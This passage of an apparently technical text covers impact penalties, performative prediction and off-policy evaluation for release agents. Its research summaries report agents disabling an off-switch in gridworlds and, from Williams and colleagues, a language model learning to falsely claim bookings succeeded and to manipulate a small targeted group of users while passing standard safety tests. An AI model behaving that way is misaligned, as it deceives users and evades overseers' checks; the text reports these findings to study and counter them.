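where r is the ordinary reward, d measures how far the current state is from some baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty. They prefer a penalty to a ban because some irreversible changes are worth making. A robot can cross a room without breaking a vase, but it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs.

The simplest measure is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. But the penalty then reaches its maximum with the first irreversible change, so an agent that has deleted one customer's records has no reason to spare the rest. Relative reachability instead counts the states that the agent can no longer reach. Let R(x; y) be 1 if the agent can get from state x to state y, and 0 if it can't. Then

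d = (1/N) Σₛ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

where the sum covers all N states. In a discounted version, R is lower for states that take longer to reach.

For example, three customer records, each either intact or deleted, have eight possible states. While all three are intact, the agent can reach all eight. After it deletes one, it can reach only the four in which that record is gone, so the penalty is 4/8 = 0.5. After it deletes all three, the penalty is 7/8 = 0.875. The simpler measure gives 1 in both cases.

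Even the relative reachability penalty is far from proportional to the damage. Each deletion halves the number of reachable states, so with thousands of records the penalty reaches 0.999 after ten deletions, and deleting the rest adds almost nothing. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, but someone has to supply the weights.

### Preserving the ability to do other things

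Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure the agent's ability to pursue other goals. In their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), the designers choose a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. For each goal i, the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the best long-run return it could still get on that goal after taking action a in state s. It compares this with the return after doing nothing, written ∅, and adds up the differences:

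Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The units of the auxiliary rewards are arbitrary, so the agent divides the penalty by a scale, usually the total it could get after doing nothing:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The table applies this to a made-up release with three auxiliary goals.

| | Hold | Release to 10%, keep old records | Release to all, convert records |
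|---|---|---|---|
| Q for returning customers to the old version | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Q for answering requests for a human quickly | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Q for exporting customers' data | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Penalty | 0 | 3 | 16 |
| Penalty divided by 25 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Ordinary reward | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Reward with λ = 10 | 0 | 5.8 | 3.6 |

Deleting records accounts for half the penalty in the last column because it makes going back so difficult, even though none of the goals is about deletion. The agent releases to everyone when λ is below about 5.8 and always holds when λ is above about 58.

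The penalty also applies when the agent gets better at exporting data. Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses so that the agent will accept correction. If engineers are about to switch the agent off, doing nothing will soon leave it unable to pursue any goal. Preventing the shutdown therefore counts as a gain in ability, which a penalty on losses alone would not discourage.

AUP measures what the agent can do, which may differ from what customers can do. The accountants' loss of their export tool affects the penalty only if an auxiliary goal depends on that tool.

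### Choosing the baseline

An impact penalty needs a baseline to compare the agent's effects with, and each of the usual choices can encourage some odd behaviour.

The *starting state* is the world as it was when the agent began. The world also changes for other reasons, and an agent with this baseline may try to prevent those changes. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person, and the agent takes the sushi off the belt because eating it would be irreversible. Similarly, a release agent might make accounts hard to close to keep customers from leaving, even though some leave every month anyway.

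The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would now be if the agent had never acted. With this baseline, the agent is no longer penalized for other people's changes, but it has a reason to undo its own good work. In another simulation, the agent gets a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent is penalized at every later step while the vase is intact. The agent therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt. A release agent that had rescued corrupted files could have the same reason to let them be lost afterwards.

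The *stepwise inaction* baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that one step. It penalizes each effect once, and the agent gains nothing by undoing the effect. However, it may barely penalize delayed effects. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that will be switched off unless it disables the switch within two steps. If the agent could still disable the switch at the next step, disabling it now changes little. With a discount factor of 0.996, the penalty is 1, whereas comparing with actually being switched off would make it 250.

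The remedy is to predict further ahead. The agent compares the predicted results of acting once and then doing nothing for several steps with the predicted results of doing nothing throughout. If converting customers' records takes four weeks, the predictions must cover at least four weeks, and the firm needs a model that can predict that far ahead well enough.

Doing nothing isn't always safe. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. If side effects are measured against doing nothing, the agent wouldn't be penalized for spilling coffee, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. For a release agent halfway through a conversion, a better baseline might be the firm's tested procedure for reversing it.

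### Gridworlds and a text game

Turner and colleagues compared these choices in five gridworlds, where an agent moves around a small board for at most 20 steps. The table shows whether each agent avoided the side effect.

| Method | Crate stuck in a corner | Bumping into a person | Disabling the off-switch | Putting the vase back | Blocking a pallet meant for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
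| AUP, starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AUP, stepwise inaction with lookahead | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The auxiliary goals were 30 random reward functions, and as few as five were enough to change the agent's behaviour. Turner and colleagues explain that many goals depend on the same things. Breaking a factory machine, for example, interferes with making every product that needs it. Krakovna and colleagues found that AUP and relative reachability performed about equally well with the stepwise baseline, so the baseline seems to matter more than the choice of measure.

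These experiments were very different from a software release. The AUP agent that passed all five tests had a perfect model of its world, and a version without one disabled the off-switch. The agents learned the auxiliary values by acting at random for 4,000 practice episodes. A release agent that learned this way with real customers would delete many records before it learned the effects of deleting them. Krakovna and colleagues chose β using a hidden score of what the designers wanted, and a firm doesn't have such a score. They say that exact relative reachability is impractical beyond gridworlds because it compares every pair of states.

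*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP to language models by replacing the Q-values with ratings from other models. In a text adventure game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how useful each available action was, and five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated the same actions on criteria such as harm and honesty. The penalty was the total difference between the Haiku copies' ratings of an action and their ratings of the safest action available. The algorithm raised λ after a violation and lowered it otherwise, much like the multiplier that enforces a cap on harm.

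| Limit on avoidable ethical violations | Measured rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The violation rates stayed near their limits, as they did in a separate test on coding tasks. With the loosest limit, the agent kept all of its reward while violations fell by about two fifths. But the averages come from only ten runs of 100 steps, and the rewards varied widely between runs. Sonnet also counted the violations, and the same count determined which action was safest. The overseers judged how an action looked, which is easier than predicting what it would make impossible, so the results are only indirect evidence about side effects.

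The method has a mathematical guarantee, but it is weak when there are few rounds. If λ starts at zero, the average loss over T rounds is at most

α + (λ̄/η + D + 1) / T

where α is the target, η is the step size, D is the longest delay before a loss becomes known, and λ̄ is a value of λ that makes the agent always choose the safe action. Take a weekly release agent with a target of 5%, a step size of 0.1, λ̄ = 0.8 and complaints that arrive up to four weeks late. After a year, the limit is 5% + 13/52 = 30%. Overman and Bayati also say that the method is less suitable for very rare catastrophes, because it controls only a long-run average.

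### Predictions that change what they predict

Impact penalties treat change as a cost. But some of the changes that an agent causes also come back to it as training data.

Suppose the firm's model predicts how many of every 100 customers will ask for a human, and the firm hires staff to match. More staff means shorter queues, which encourage more customers to ask. If the deployed prediction is θ, the average number who ask is 10 + 0.5θ. The firm starts with a prediction of 0 and sees 10 requests. It retrains the model to predict 10 and sees 15. The next predictions are 15 and 17.5, and they approach 20, where the prediction matches the outcome it causes.

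Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is about. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from deploying model θ, and let ℓ be the model's loss, such as its squared error. Retraining chooses

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ on data from D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives back the same model, as it does at 20. Retraining converges to a unique stable model if

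ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the model. The constant γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β limits how fast the loss's slope changes as the model or the data changes. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. In the staffing example, ε is 0.5, and each round of retraining halves the remaining distance to 20.

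If the factor is 1.2 instead, the condition fails and the predictions are 0, 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7, 74.4 and 99.3. After six rounds of retraining, the firm hires enough people to talk to almost everyone.

Predictions can also overshoot. Suppose a support line announces a predicted wait of θ minutes, some callers hang up when they hear a long one, and the actual wait averages 44 − 1.2θ minutes. Starting from 15, retraining gives 26, 12.8, 28.6 and 9.6, and the swings keep growing. If the firm retrains on equal amounts of data from its last two models, the predictions become 15, 26, 19.4, 16.8, 22.3 and 20.6, and they settle at 20. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that using data from earlier models can make retraining converge in a broader class of problems. Older data wouldn't stop the runaway hiring, though,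 because they push the model in the same direction as the new data.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, stresses that retraining isn't guaranteed to converge if any of the theorem's assumptions fails. Large neural networks generally don't have the kind of loss that the theorem requires, so a firm can't rely on it to show that a retrained assistant will converge. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. Customers who remember last year's bad version may respond differently even if the firm has since fixed it.

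### A stable point can be a bad one

At 20 requests, the firm's prediction is accurate, but half of those requests exist only because the firm predicted them. Whether 20 is better than 10 depends on whether the customers who made the extra requests needed a human, and the firm can't tell that from the model's accuracy.

Retraining can even lead steadily to the worst available choice. Suppose the firm puts an effort θ between 0 and 1 into maintaining a feature. Demand is 0.8θ, because people use a well-maintained feature more, and profit is demand × θ − θ²/2. If the firm treats the latest demand as fixed, it will calculate that profit is highest when θ equals that demand.

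| Round | Effort | Resulting demand | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Eventually | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each decision is optimal for the data the firm has, yet the firm abandons a feature that would have earned 0.30 in every round. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the unique stable point can be the worst point even when ε is below γ/β and retraining converges. This happens in both its example and this one when ε is more than half of γ/β.

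Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the distance between the stable model and the best model is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is how strongly the loss responds to the data. In the feature example that limit is 1.6, which is larger than the whole range of possible efforts, so it doesn't show that the two models are close. The bound is more useful when the model has little influence on the data.

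Even the model with the lowest error may not be the best one for the firm. Suppose the chance that a customer renews is 0.6 + 0.2f, where f is a forecast that the sales staff see and act on. The stable forecast, 0.75, is accurate. But a forecast of 0.83 raises the actual chance to 0.77, and the average squared error falls from 0.188 to 0.183 because the outcome is less uncertain. An algorithm that minimised this error directly would therefore learn to make forecasts that are too high.

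### The incentive to change the audience

Ordinary retraining doesn't optimize for changes to the data that would improve an algorithm's score, because it treats the data as given. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that a small change to the training procedure can make an algorithm start to optimize for them. Auto-induced distributional shift is change in the data caused by the algorithm itself. It can be desirable, as when a collision warning prevents the collision it predicted. Behdin and colleagues report that Lyft's matching system, which constantly changes where its drivers are, brought in over $30 million in extra revenue a year and shortened pick-up times. The shift is a concern when a system improves its score by making people easier to predict or please.

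Krueger and colleagues built a simple test in which cooperating lowers an agent's current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. An agent designed to maximise only immediate reward should never cooperate, and agents trained with a standard algorithm almost never did. They then used population-based training, which runs many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each agent still learned only from immediate reward, but selection favoured agents that were benefiting from earlier cooperation.

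Besides selection, mistaken credit assignment caused cooperation. Q-learning with a discount factor of zero kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The agent usually repeated its last action, so it credited the current action with the benefit of the previous one.

A firm might use short-sighted training, such as a bandit algorithm or MONA, to remove bad incentives. If it then trains several assistants on immediate reward and keeps the one with the best monthly figures, it brings the longer-term incentive back.

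In a simulated news service, reading an article increased a reader's interest in similar ones, and readers who disliked the recommendations visited less often. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but readers' interests changed faster and further. The audience also narrowed more quickly, usually to a single type of reader after a few hundred steps. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, population-based training caused more change only when accuracy exceeded 60%, so a weak system could pass a test that a stronger one would fail.

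Krueger and colleagues rotated the agents through separate copies of the environment, so that one agent's investment would benefit another. This nearly eliminated cooperation in the simple tests, except in some small populations, but it didn't work in the news simulation. The simulation assumes that recommendations change readers, so it can't show how strong the effect is in real life.

### Training on users' approval

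Chat models can more directly influence the people who rate them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

In one task, the model tried to book a ticket, but the tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating when the model admitted it. Within a few rounds, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to make the user doubt whether to take the trip. In simulated therapy conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, violence and theft when users wanted support for doing these things.

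The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users willing to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify those users from their background information and behaved properly with everyone else. A hypothetical example shows how this can earn more approval than giving everyone honest advice. Suppose 98% of users approve of honest advice 80% of the time and of harmful encouragement 20% of the time. The other 2% approve of honest advice 20% of the time and of harmful encouragement 90% of the time.

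| Policy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 78.8% |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 21.4% |
| Harmful encouragement for the 2% only | 80.2% |

Targeting raises average approval by 1.4 percentage points, so the firm could mistake it for a modest improvement. A small random audit could miss the targeting, just as it could miss the rare false promises of refunds.

The obvious countermeasures helped less than the researchers expected. Adding general safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations worked better in some tasks. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead, which is harder to detect. Standard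 tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users.

The users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward harm. They describe one of their four settings, in which users have good experiences after harmful choices, as unrealistic. Their results show what training can do when such users exist, but not how common they are. The researchers also cite a user study by Wen and others, published around the same time, in which models trained on people's ratings learned to mislead real evaluators. GPT-4o's later sycophancy showed a similar risk in a widely used product, though it isn't evidence of targeting.

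### Limiting the influence

The most dependable remedy is to take away the harmful action. The firm can require a tested backup before any records are converted and a person's approval before any feature is removed. If 3% of newly exposed users ask for a human and the staff can handle 1,000 requests a day, a limit of 33,000 new users a day prevents the overload. In the booking task, software could show the user the tool's error message directly, so lying would no longer work. This approach works only if people foresee the harm, and it is much less effective for conversation, because nobody can list every sentence that might discourage a traveller.

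Penalising the changes an agent causes covers harms nobody has foreseen, but it is hard to choose a baseline for changes in people. The firm could leave some customers with a fixed assistant and penalise the new one if its customers' requests drift away from those of customers with the fixed assistant. That would also penalise an assistant for teaching customers to solve their own problems. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between removing an agent's incentive to change people's preferences and giving it an incentive to keep them fixed. They usually prefer removing the incentive, because people should be able to change their minds in response to good arguments.

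That suggests a third remedy, a reward that ignores whatever the agent achieves by influencing the user. The firm could judge the booking assistant on the customer's original request, so that if the booking fails, the assistant gets no reward for talking the customer out of the trip. But it also gets no reward for giving a good reason to cancel, such as a coming storm. Alternatively, as in MONA, reviewers could rate each reply without seeing how the customer reacted. Williams and colleagues think that reviewers can be manipulated too, though a model usually knows less about them and can't tailor its replies to their individual weaknesses. They also say it is unclear whether any of the remedies other researchers have proposed is enough without unrealistic assumptions.

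Restricting a release agent's available actions is probably enough to prevent most irreversible damage. For a retrained assistant, the firm should make user ratings only a small part of the reward and test directly for targeting. To do this, the firm can take requests from its own training conversations, change only the description of the customer, and compare the replies. Williams and colleagues ran this test on a model trained with a user population that was 2% gameable, and the model's advice changed with the customer's character.

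## Testing a release policy on past data

### Reweighting the log

Before a firm lets a release agent act, it can use records of past releases to estimate how the agent's policy would have performed. This is off-policy evaluation, and its simplest method, importance weighting, multiplies each logged reward by

w = π(a) / π₀(a)

and averages the results. Here π₀(a) is the probability that the old policy gave to the logged action, and π(a) is the probability that the new policy would give it. If q(a) is the average reward for action a, the new policy is worth Σ π(a) q(a). Multiplying and dividing each term by π₀(a) turns this into Σ π₀(a) × w × q(a), which is the average weighted reward in data from the old policy.

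Suppose the customer-service firm has a log of 200 weekly decisions, covering almost four years. Each round has a new version and a reward that counts everything that version eventually gained or lost.

| Action | Rounds | Old probability | New probability | Weight | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 100 | 50% | 20% | 0.4 | 0 |
| Release to 10% first | 80 | 40% | 60% | 1.5 | 7 |
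| Release to everyone | 20 | 10% | 20% | 2 | −3 |

The old policy earned (80 × 7 − 20 × 3) / 200 = 2.5 per round. The estimate for the new one is (1.5 × 560 − 2 × 60) / 200 = 3.6.

The log is much less informative about a policy that always releases to everyone. Only 20 rounds match that policy, and each has a weight of 1/0.1 = 10. In the earlier example, a good version gains 10 and a faulty one loses 120, so an average of −3 means that 18 of the 20 versions were good and two were faulty. If one of those two had been good, the estimate would have been +3.5. If the true fault rate is 10%, a sample of 20 has a 39% chance of containing at most one faulty version, so the firm would often mistake this losing policy for a profitable one.

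If one release affects the next, for instance by leaving engineers with a backlog of repairs, the firm has to evaluate whole sequences of decisions. The weight of a sequence is the product of the weights of its rounds. The old policy had a probability of 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, of releasing to everyone five times in a row. The log has only 40 separate stretches of five rounds, so it almost certainly contains no match, in which case the estimate is zero whatever the new policy's true value. Weighting each reward only by the decisions made up to that point helps, but the fifth reward still counts only if all five decisions match.

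Longer sequences are a problem even for a policy close to the old one. A common rule of thumb for estimating how much data the records are worth is to divide their number by the average squared weight, which is 1.38 per round for the new policy in the table. The 200 single rounds are worth about 145 rounds collected under the new policy, but the 40 five-round stretches are worth only about eight such stretches.

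### Why human decisions make poor logs

Importance weighting needs recorded action probabilities and an old policy that took each action under study at least some of the time. Rawat adds that an analyst can read the result as the effect of changing the policy only under further conditions. One is that the records include everything that influenced both the decision and its outcome.

Managers' decisions often fail all of these requirements. A manager doesn't choose to release with a probability of 10%, and may know things that nobody wrote down. Suppose engineers privately vouch for a fifth of all versions. Those versions have a fault rate of 2% and the rest have a fault rate of 12%, for an overall rate of 10%. Managers release half of the vouched-for versions to everyone and never do so with the others. An analyst who sees only the decisions would find that managers released to everyone in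 10% of rounds, with an average reward of 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 120 = 7.4. Importance weighting would then value a policy of always releasing at 7.4, when its true value is −3.

Even if the firm had recorded the engineers' opinions, the analyst couldn't have learned from the log what would happen if a version without an engineer's support went to everyone, because none ever did. Gazi and colleagues review methods that try to correct for unrecorded influences, but these need other information, such as a variable that affected the decision and had no direct effect on the outcome.

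Collecting better data from the start is easier. When managers find two exposure levels equally reasonable, they could let software choose at random and record the probability. The first trial of HeartSteps, an app that encourages people to walk, sent or withheld suggestions at random, with fixed probabilities of 60% and 40%. Later versions used a learning algorithm but kept its probabilities away from 0 and 1. Gazi and colleagues say this limit probably reduced the reward during the trial but made the data more useful for designing the next version. A release agent shouldn't randomize over actions that the firm considers dangerous, so the firm will have to judge those another way.

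### Adding a model of the reward

An analyst can also fit a model f(x, a) that predicts the reward for action a in situation x, then average its predictions for the actions that the new policy would take. This uses every round in the log, but any error in the model passes directly into the estimate. The doubly robust estimator uses importance weighting to correct the model's errors. For each round, it computes

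Σₐ π(a | x) f(x, a) + w × (r − f(x, a_logged))

and then averages over the log. The first part is the model's prediction for the new policy, and the second is the weighted error of its prediction for what actually happened.

The doubly robust estimate removes some of the noise in importance weighting. Suppose that, by chance, the old policy had released to everyone in 26 rounds instead of 20, with the same average reward of −3. Importance weighting would then give always releasing an estimated value of 10 × 26 × (−3) / 200 = −3.9. With a model that predicts −2.5, the doubly robust estimate is −2.5 + 10 × 26 × (−0.5) / 200 = −3.15.

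Doubly robust estimation can also correct for wrong probabilities. If the software had recorded 10% for an action it actually took 20% of the time, about 40 rounds would match and importance weighting would give −6. If the model correctly predicts −3, its errors average out to zero and the estimate stays at −3. The method is called doubly robust because, with enough data, it gives the right answer if either the model or the probabilities are correct.

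The estimator can't supply missing information, though. In the example with the engineers, a model fitted to the log would also predict 7.4 for a full release, and its errors on the logged releases would average zero, so the doubly robust estimate would be 7.4. The estimator also helps little with rare faults unless the model can predict which versions have them. The estimate for always releasing has a standard error of about 8.7 with importance weighting alone, and adding a model that predicts −3 for every version hardly changes the error. A model that used the results of pre-release tests might do better.

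### Data from an algorithm that learns

A firm that already uses a learning algorithm can log exact probabilities, but simple averages of its data are too low because the algorithm used earlier results to choose what to try next.

*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two options and three trials. Suppose the assistant can open with question A or question B, and each solves the problem half the time. The algorithm tries each question on one customer, then asks the third customer whichever did better, or A if they tied.

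| First two results | Third customer gets | Expected success rate recorded for A |
|---|---|---|
| Both work | A | 0.75 |
| Only A works | A | 0.75 |
| Neither works | A | 0.25 |
| Only B works | B | 0 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the recorded success rates of A and B each average 0.4375 instead of 0.5. If A succeeds and B fails, the algorithm tries A again, and the next result tends to bring A's average down. If A fails and B succeeds, the algorithm abandons A, so A's low average is never corrected.

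Nie and colleagues prove that no option's average result overstates its true mean in expectation if the algorithm meets two conditions. Improving an option's record must never make the algorithm less likely to choose it, and when the algorithm passes over an option, that option's record must not affect which of the others it picks. Several standard bandit algorithms meet both conditions. The downward bias disappears only if an option's results have no influence on how often the algorithm tries it. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) reports the same bias in a simulation of 10,000 runs with three options and 200 trials each, in which two common algorithms underrated all three options on average. These results apply when the number of trials is fixed in advance. A team that stops an experiment as soon as an option looks good can overrate it.

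The bias can also distort comparisons. If A's true success rate is 90% and B's is 80%, the formula Nie and colleagues derive for the three-trial example gives average recorded rates of 86.4% and 79.2%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to about 7. A release agent that never tried another full release after one bad week with it would have a similar problem, because its log would make its caution look more justified than it was.

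One way to correct the bias is to set aside a random sample of customers whose results never influence the algorithm, and estimate the true rates from their results alone. Nie and colleagues propose another method, which estimates the rates while accounting for the algorithm's use of earlier results to choose options. In their experiments, this reduced both the bias and the overall error.

Importance weighting also removes the bias, as long as the algorithm never rules an option out completely. But if the probability of choosing an option falls from 50% to 1%, the weight rises from 2 to 100, and a few late results can dominate the estimate. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) therefore adjusts how much each round counts in a doubly robust estimate, to control that round's contribution to the variance. With enough data,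 the resulting test statistic follows a normal distribution, so analysts can calculate confidence intervals in the usual way. *Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference* (2021) extends this approach to algorithms that also use information about each customer. The extended method allows exploration to decline over time but not to stop.

These corrections matter most when the options are hard to tell apart. *Adaptive Off-Policy Inference for M-Estimators Under Model Misspecification* (2025) explains that an assumption behind some simpler methods typically fails for common bandit algorithms when two options are equally good. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) calculates the size of the bias for widely used algorithms, but only stable ones, which roughly means that the number of times they try each option becomes predictable.

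When an assistant learns from all its customers together, one customer's reaction affects how the assistant treats the next, so their records aren't independent. Gazi and colleagues report that standard formulas therefore understate the uncertainty in estimates.

### Forecasting instead of looking back

Even a perfect estimate of how a policy would have performed last year may be a poor forecast for next year, because the environment can change. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023) distinguish passive change, which has outside causes, from active change, which the agent's own actions cause.

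For passive change, an earlier method, Prognosticator, estimates the new policy's value separately in each past period, fits a trend to those estimates and extends it to forecast future value. If a policy would have earned 10, 9, 8 and 7 in the last four quarters, its average is 8.5 but its forecast for the next quarter is 6.

The firm's log is too small for this. Dividing the 200 rounds into four periods leaves about five full releases in each. One more faulty version among five lowers their average by 26, so a decline from 10 to 7 would be undetectable.

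Extending the trend can also be wrong in principle if the agent causes the change. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a robot that earns 8 by walking to complete a task and 10 by running. Running wears out its motors, which lowers later rewards for both walking and running. If each run lowers them by 1%, a robot that always runs earns less than 8 a day from the 24th day onwards. In a log from a robot that mostly walked, rewards would decline only slowly, and a method that treated the decline as having outside causes would favor running every day.

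Releases can have the same effect. Suppose each full release tires customers and makes the next one worth 0.5 less, while other decisions don't affect its value. The old policy released to everyone in 10% of rounds, so in the log the value of a full release falls by an average of 0.05 per round, or 1 over 20 rounds. Under a policy that always releases to everyone, it would fall by 10 over the same 20 rounds.

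Chandak and colleagues correct for this in their method, OPEN, by using importance weighting twice. Let J be the new policy's performance in one episode, which is a complete run of decisions, and let J′ be its performance in the next. They prove that

expected J′ if the new policy had acted in the first episode = average of w × w′ × G′

where w and w′ are the weights for the two episodes and G′ is the reward that the old policy earned in the second. The first weight corrects for the actions that caused the change, and the second for the actions that produced the measured reward. If each of the firm's rounds is an episode, only two full releases in a row provide evidence about always releasing. The log has about two such pairs, each with a weight of 100.

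OPEN then estimates how each episode's performance depends on the one before. An ordinary regression would underestimate this dependence because the performance estimates are noisy. If the noise and the true performance have the same mean square, the estimated coefficient is half the true one. OPEN therefore first predicts each episode's performance from earlier episodes, whose data are uncorrelated with that episode's noise, and uses the prediction in the regression. To limit the effect of extreme weights, it applies the weights to the regression's squared errors instead of to the rewards.

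The method assumes that the way conditions change stays the same, and that past performance contains enough information to predict future performance. It also requires that the old policy took all the relevant actions often enough, and that successive performance estimates are correlated. Chandak and colleagues give an example that violates the second assumption, a motor that deteriorates without any loss of performance until it fails. Software that slowly corrupts customers' records would be just as hard to forecast.

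They tested OPEN in simulations of the robot, a car with a deteriorating engine, diabetes treatment and air ambulances. In each simulation, they logged 2,000 episodes under one policy and forecast how another policy would perform over the next 200, with 30 trials for each speed of change. A standard weighted average that ignored change worked well when conditions were constant, but its bias grew as conditions changed faster. Prognosticator did better than the average, and OPEN generally did better than both, even for diabetes, where all the change was passive. When conditions changed quickly, OPEN's forecasts sometimes varied widely from trial to trial.

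The test conditions were favourable to importance weighting because, in three of the four simulations, the old policy was an equal mixture of the new policy and random choice, so no single decision could have a weight above 2. At one decision a week, the firm would need 38 years to log 2,000 rounds. OPEN gives no confidence intervals, and Chandak and colleagues say that using it as it stands in safety-critical settings "would be irresponsible".

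### Using seasons

Some changes repeat, which makes them easier to forecast. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (Shimizu, Narita and colleagues, 2025) estimates a policy's future value from past records that share a feature with the target date, such as the season or the day of the week. To forecast next December, the firm would use records from past Decembers and give each an extra weight of 12, because December records make up a twelfth of the log. A doubly robust correction then uses a model to estimate how next December will differ from earlier ones.

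Narrower categories reduce bias but leave less data in each. With weights of 10 for a full release and 12 for December, the firm's 200 rounds would contain, on average, fewer than two full releases in December.

Shimizu and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with eight seasons that repeated each year. The method's estimates followed the policy's changing value closely, while Prognosticator's were sometimes far off. When the seasons had little influence on rewards, all the methods performed about equally.

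They also trained policies on a month of recommendations from the video app Kuaishou, for use in the following month. They measured success as watch time divided by video length. The new method scored 1.67, compared with 1.48 for the best alternative, a model that predicted rewards. But the standard deviations over ten runs were 0.63 and 0.31, so the difference could easily be chance. The scores were also off-policy estimates, since nobody showed users the videos that the policies chose. A more basic limitation for release decisions is that the method lets rewards depend on the date but not on the agent's earlier actions, so it would miss customers' growing fatigue.

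### What a simulator adds

A simulator can generate outcomes for sequences of decisions that the log doesn't contain. It can also test how an agent learns, as in the Oralytics simulations, whereas the methods above usually evaluate a fixed policy.

Gazi and colleagues describe several ways to build a simulator from past data. The simplest takes the simulated state and action, finds the most similar cases in the log, and copies the outcome of one of them. Other simulators use a model that includes expert knowledge, which is more practical when there are few records. Many simulators assume that outcomes depend only on the present state and action and that conditions stay the same, so they can't test how an agent handles change. The population also changes from one deployment to the next. HeartSteps used data from healthy, inactive adults to build simulations for its second version, which was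 for people with high blood pressure.

Errors in a simulator become errors in the policy. Suppose the firm's simulator sets the loss from a faulty full release at 60 instead of 120. An agent trained in it learns that releasing to everyone is worth 9 − 6 = +3. Testing the agent in the same simulator also gives +3, however many times the firm repeats the test. The agent may also learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. If the log contains no outages during holidays, the simulator may make holiday releases look safe, and the agent will learn to prefer them.

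The firm should therefore test each policy in several simulators with different assumptions. The following table compares releasing to everyone at once with releasing to 10% of users first. The fault rate is 10%, and the delay from the first stage reduces the gains from good versions by a tenth.

| Cost of a faulty full release | Everyone at once | 10% first, all faults found | 10% first, half of faults found |
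|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| 120 | −3 | 6.9 | 0.9 |
| 180 | −9 | 6.3 | −2.7 |

Starting at 10% is better in every row, so the firm can make that choice without knowing the exact cost. Whether it is better than holding depends on how many faults the first stage reveals, so the firm should investigate that before refining the rest of the simulator.

The firm should also build the simulator from one part of the log and check the simulator's predictions against another part. This tests only actions that the log contains. For other actions, the firm is relying on its assumptions, however realistic the simulation looks.

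### What a pre-launch test can justify

The new policy in the first table had an estimated value of 3.6, compared with 2.5 for the old one. If the first stage at 10% finds every fault, the difference of 1.1 has a standard error of about 0.9 and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.7 to 2.9. The firm can't conclude that the new policy is better, but it has some evidence that it is unlikely to be much worse. The interval is approximate because it depends on only two faulty full releases. The corresponding interval for always releasing is about −20 to 14, which is too wide to support a launch.

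A firm that compares many policies on the same log risks picking one that scored well by chance, as it does when it compares many versions of a model. Gazi and colleagues describe two safeguards. The firm can choose between policies using a cautious lower estimate of how well each performs, or it can keep the new policy close to the old one. Both favour policies that the firm can test with its log.

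A good result can justify a limited trial with real users, but it isn't enough to put the agent in charge of full releases. Rawat found that gains on past data are usually much larger than those measured in live comparisons, and a test on the log can't detect a kind of failure that has never happened. The result also applies only to the tested policy. If the agent updates itself after the first week, the firm needs to test the new policy too, or limit how far each update can move from the tested policy.

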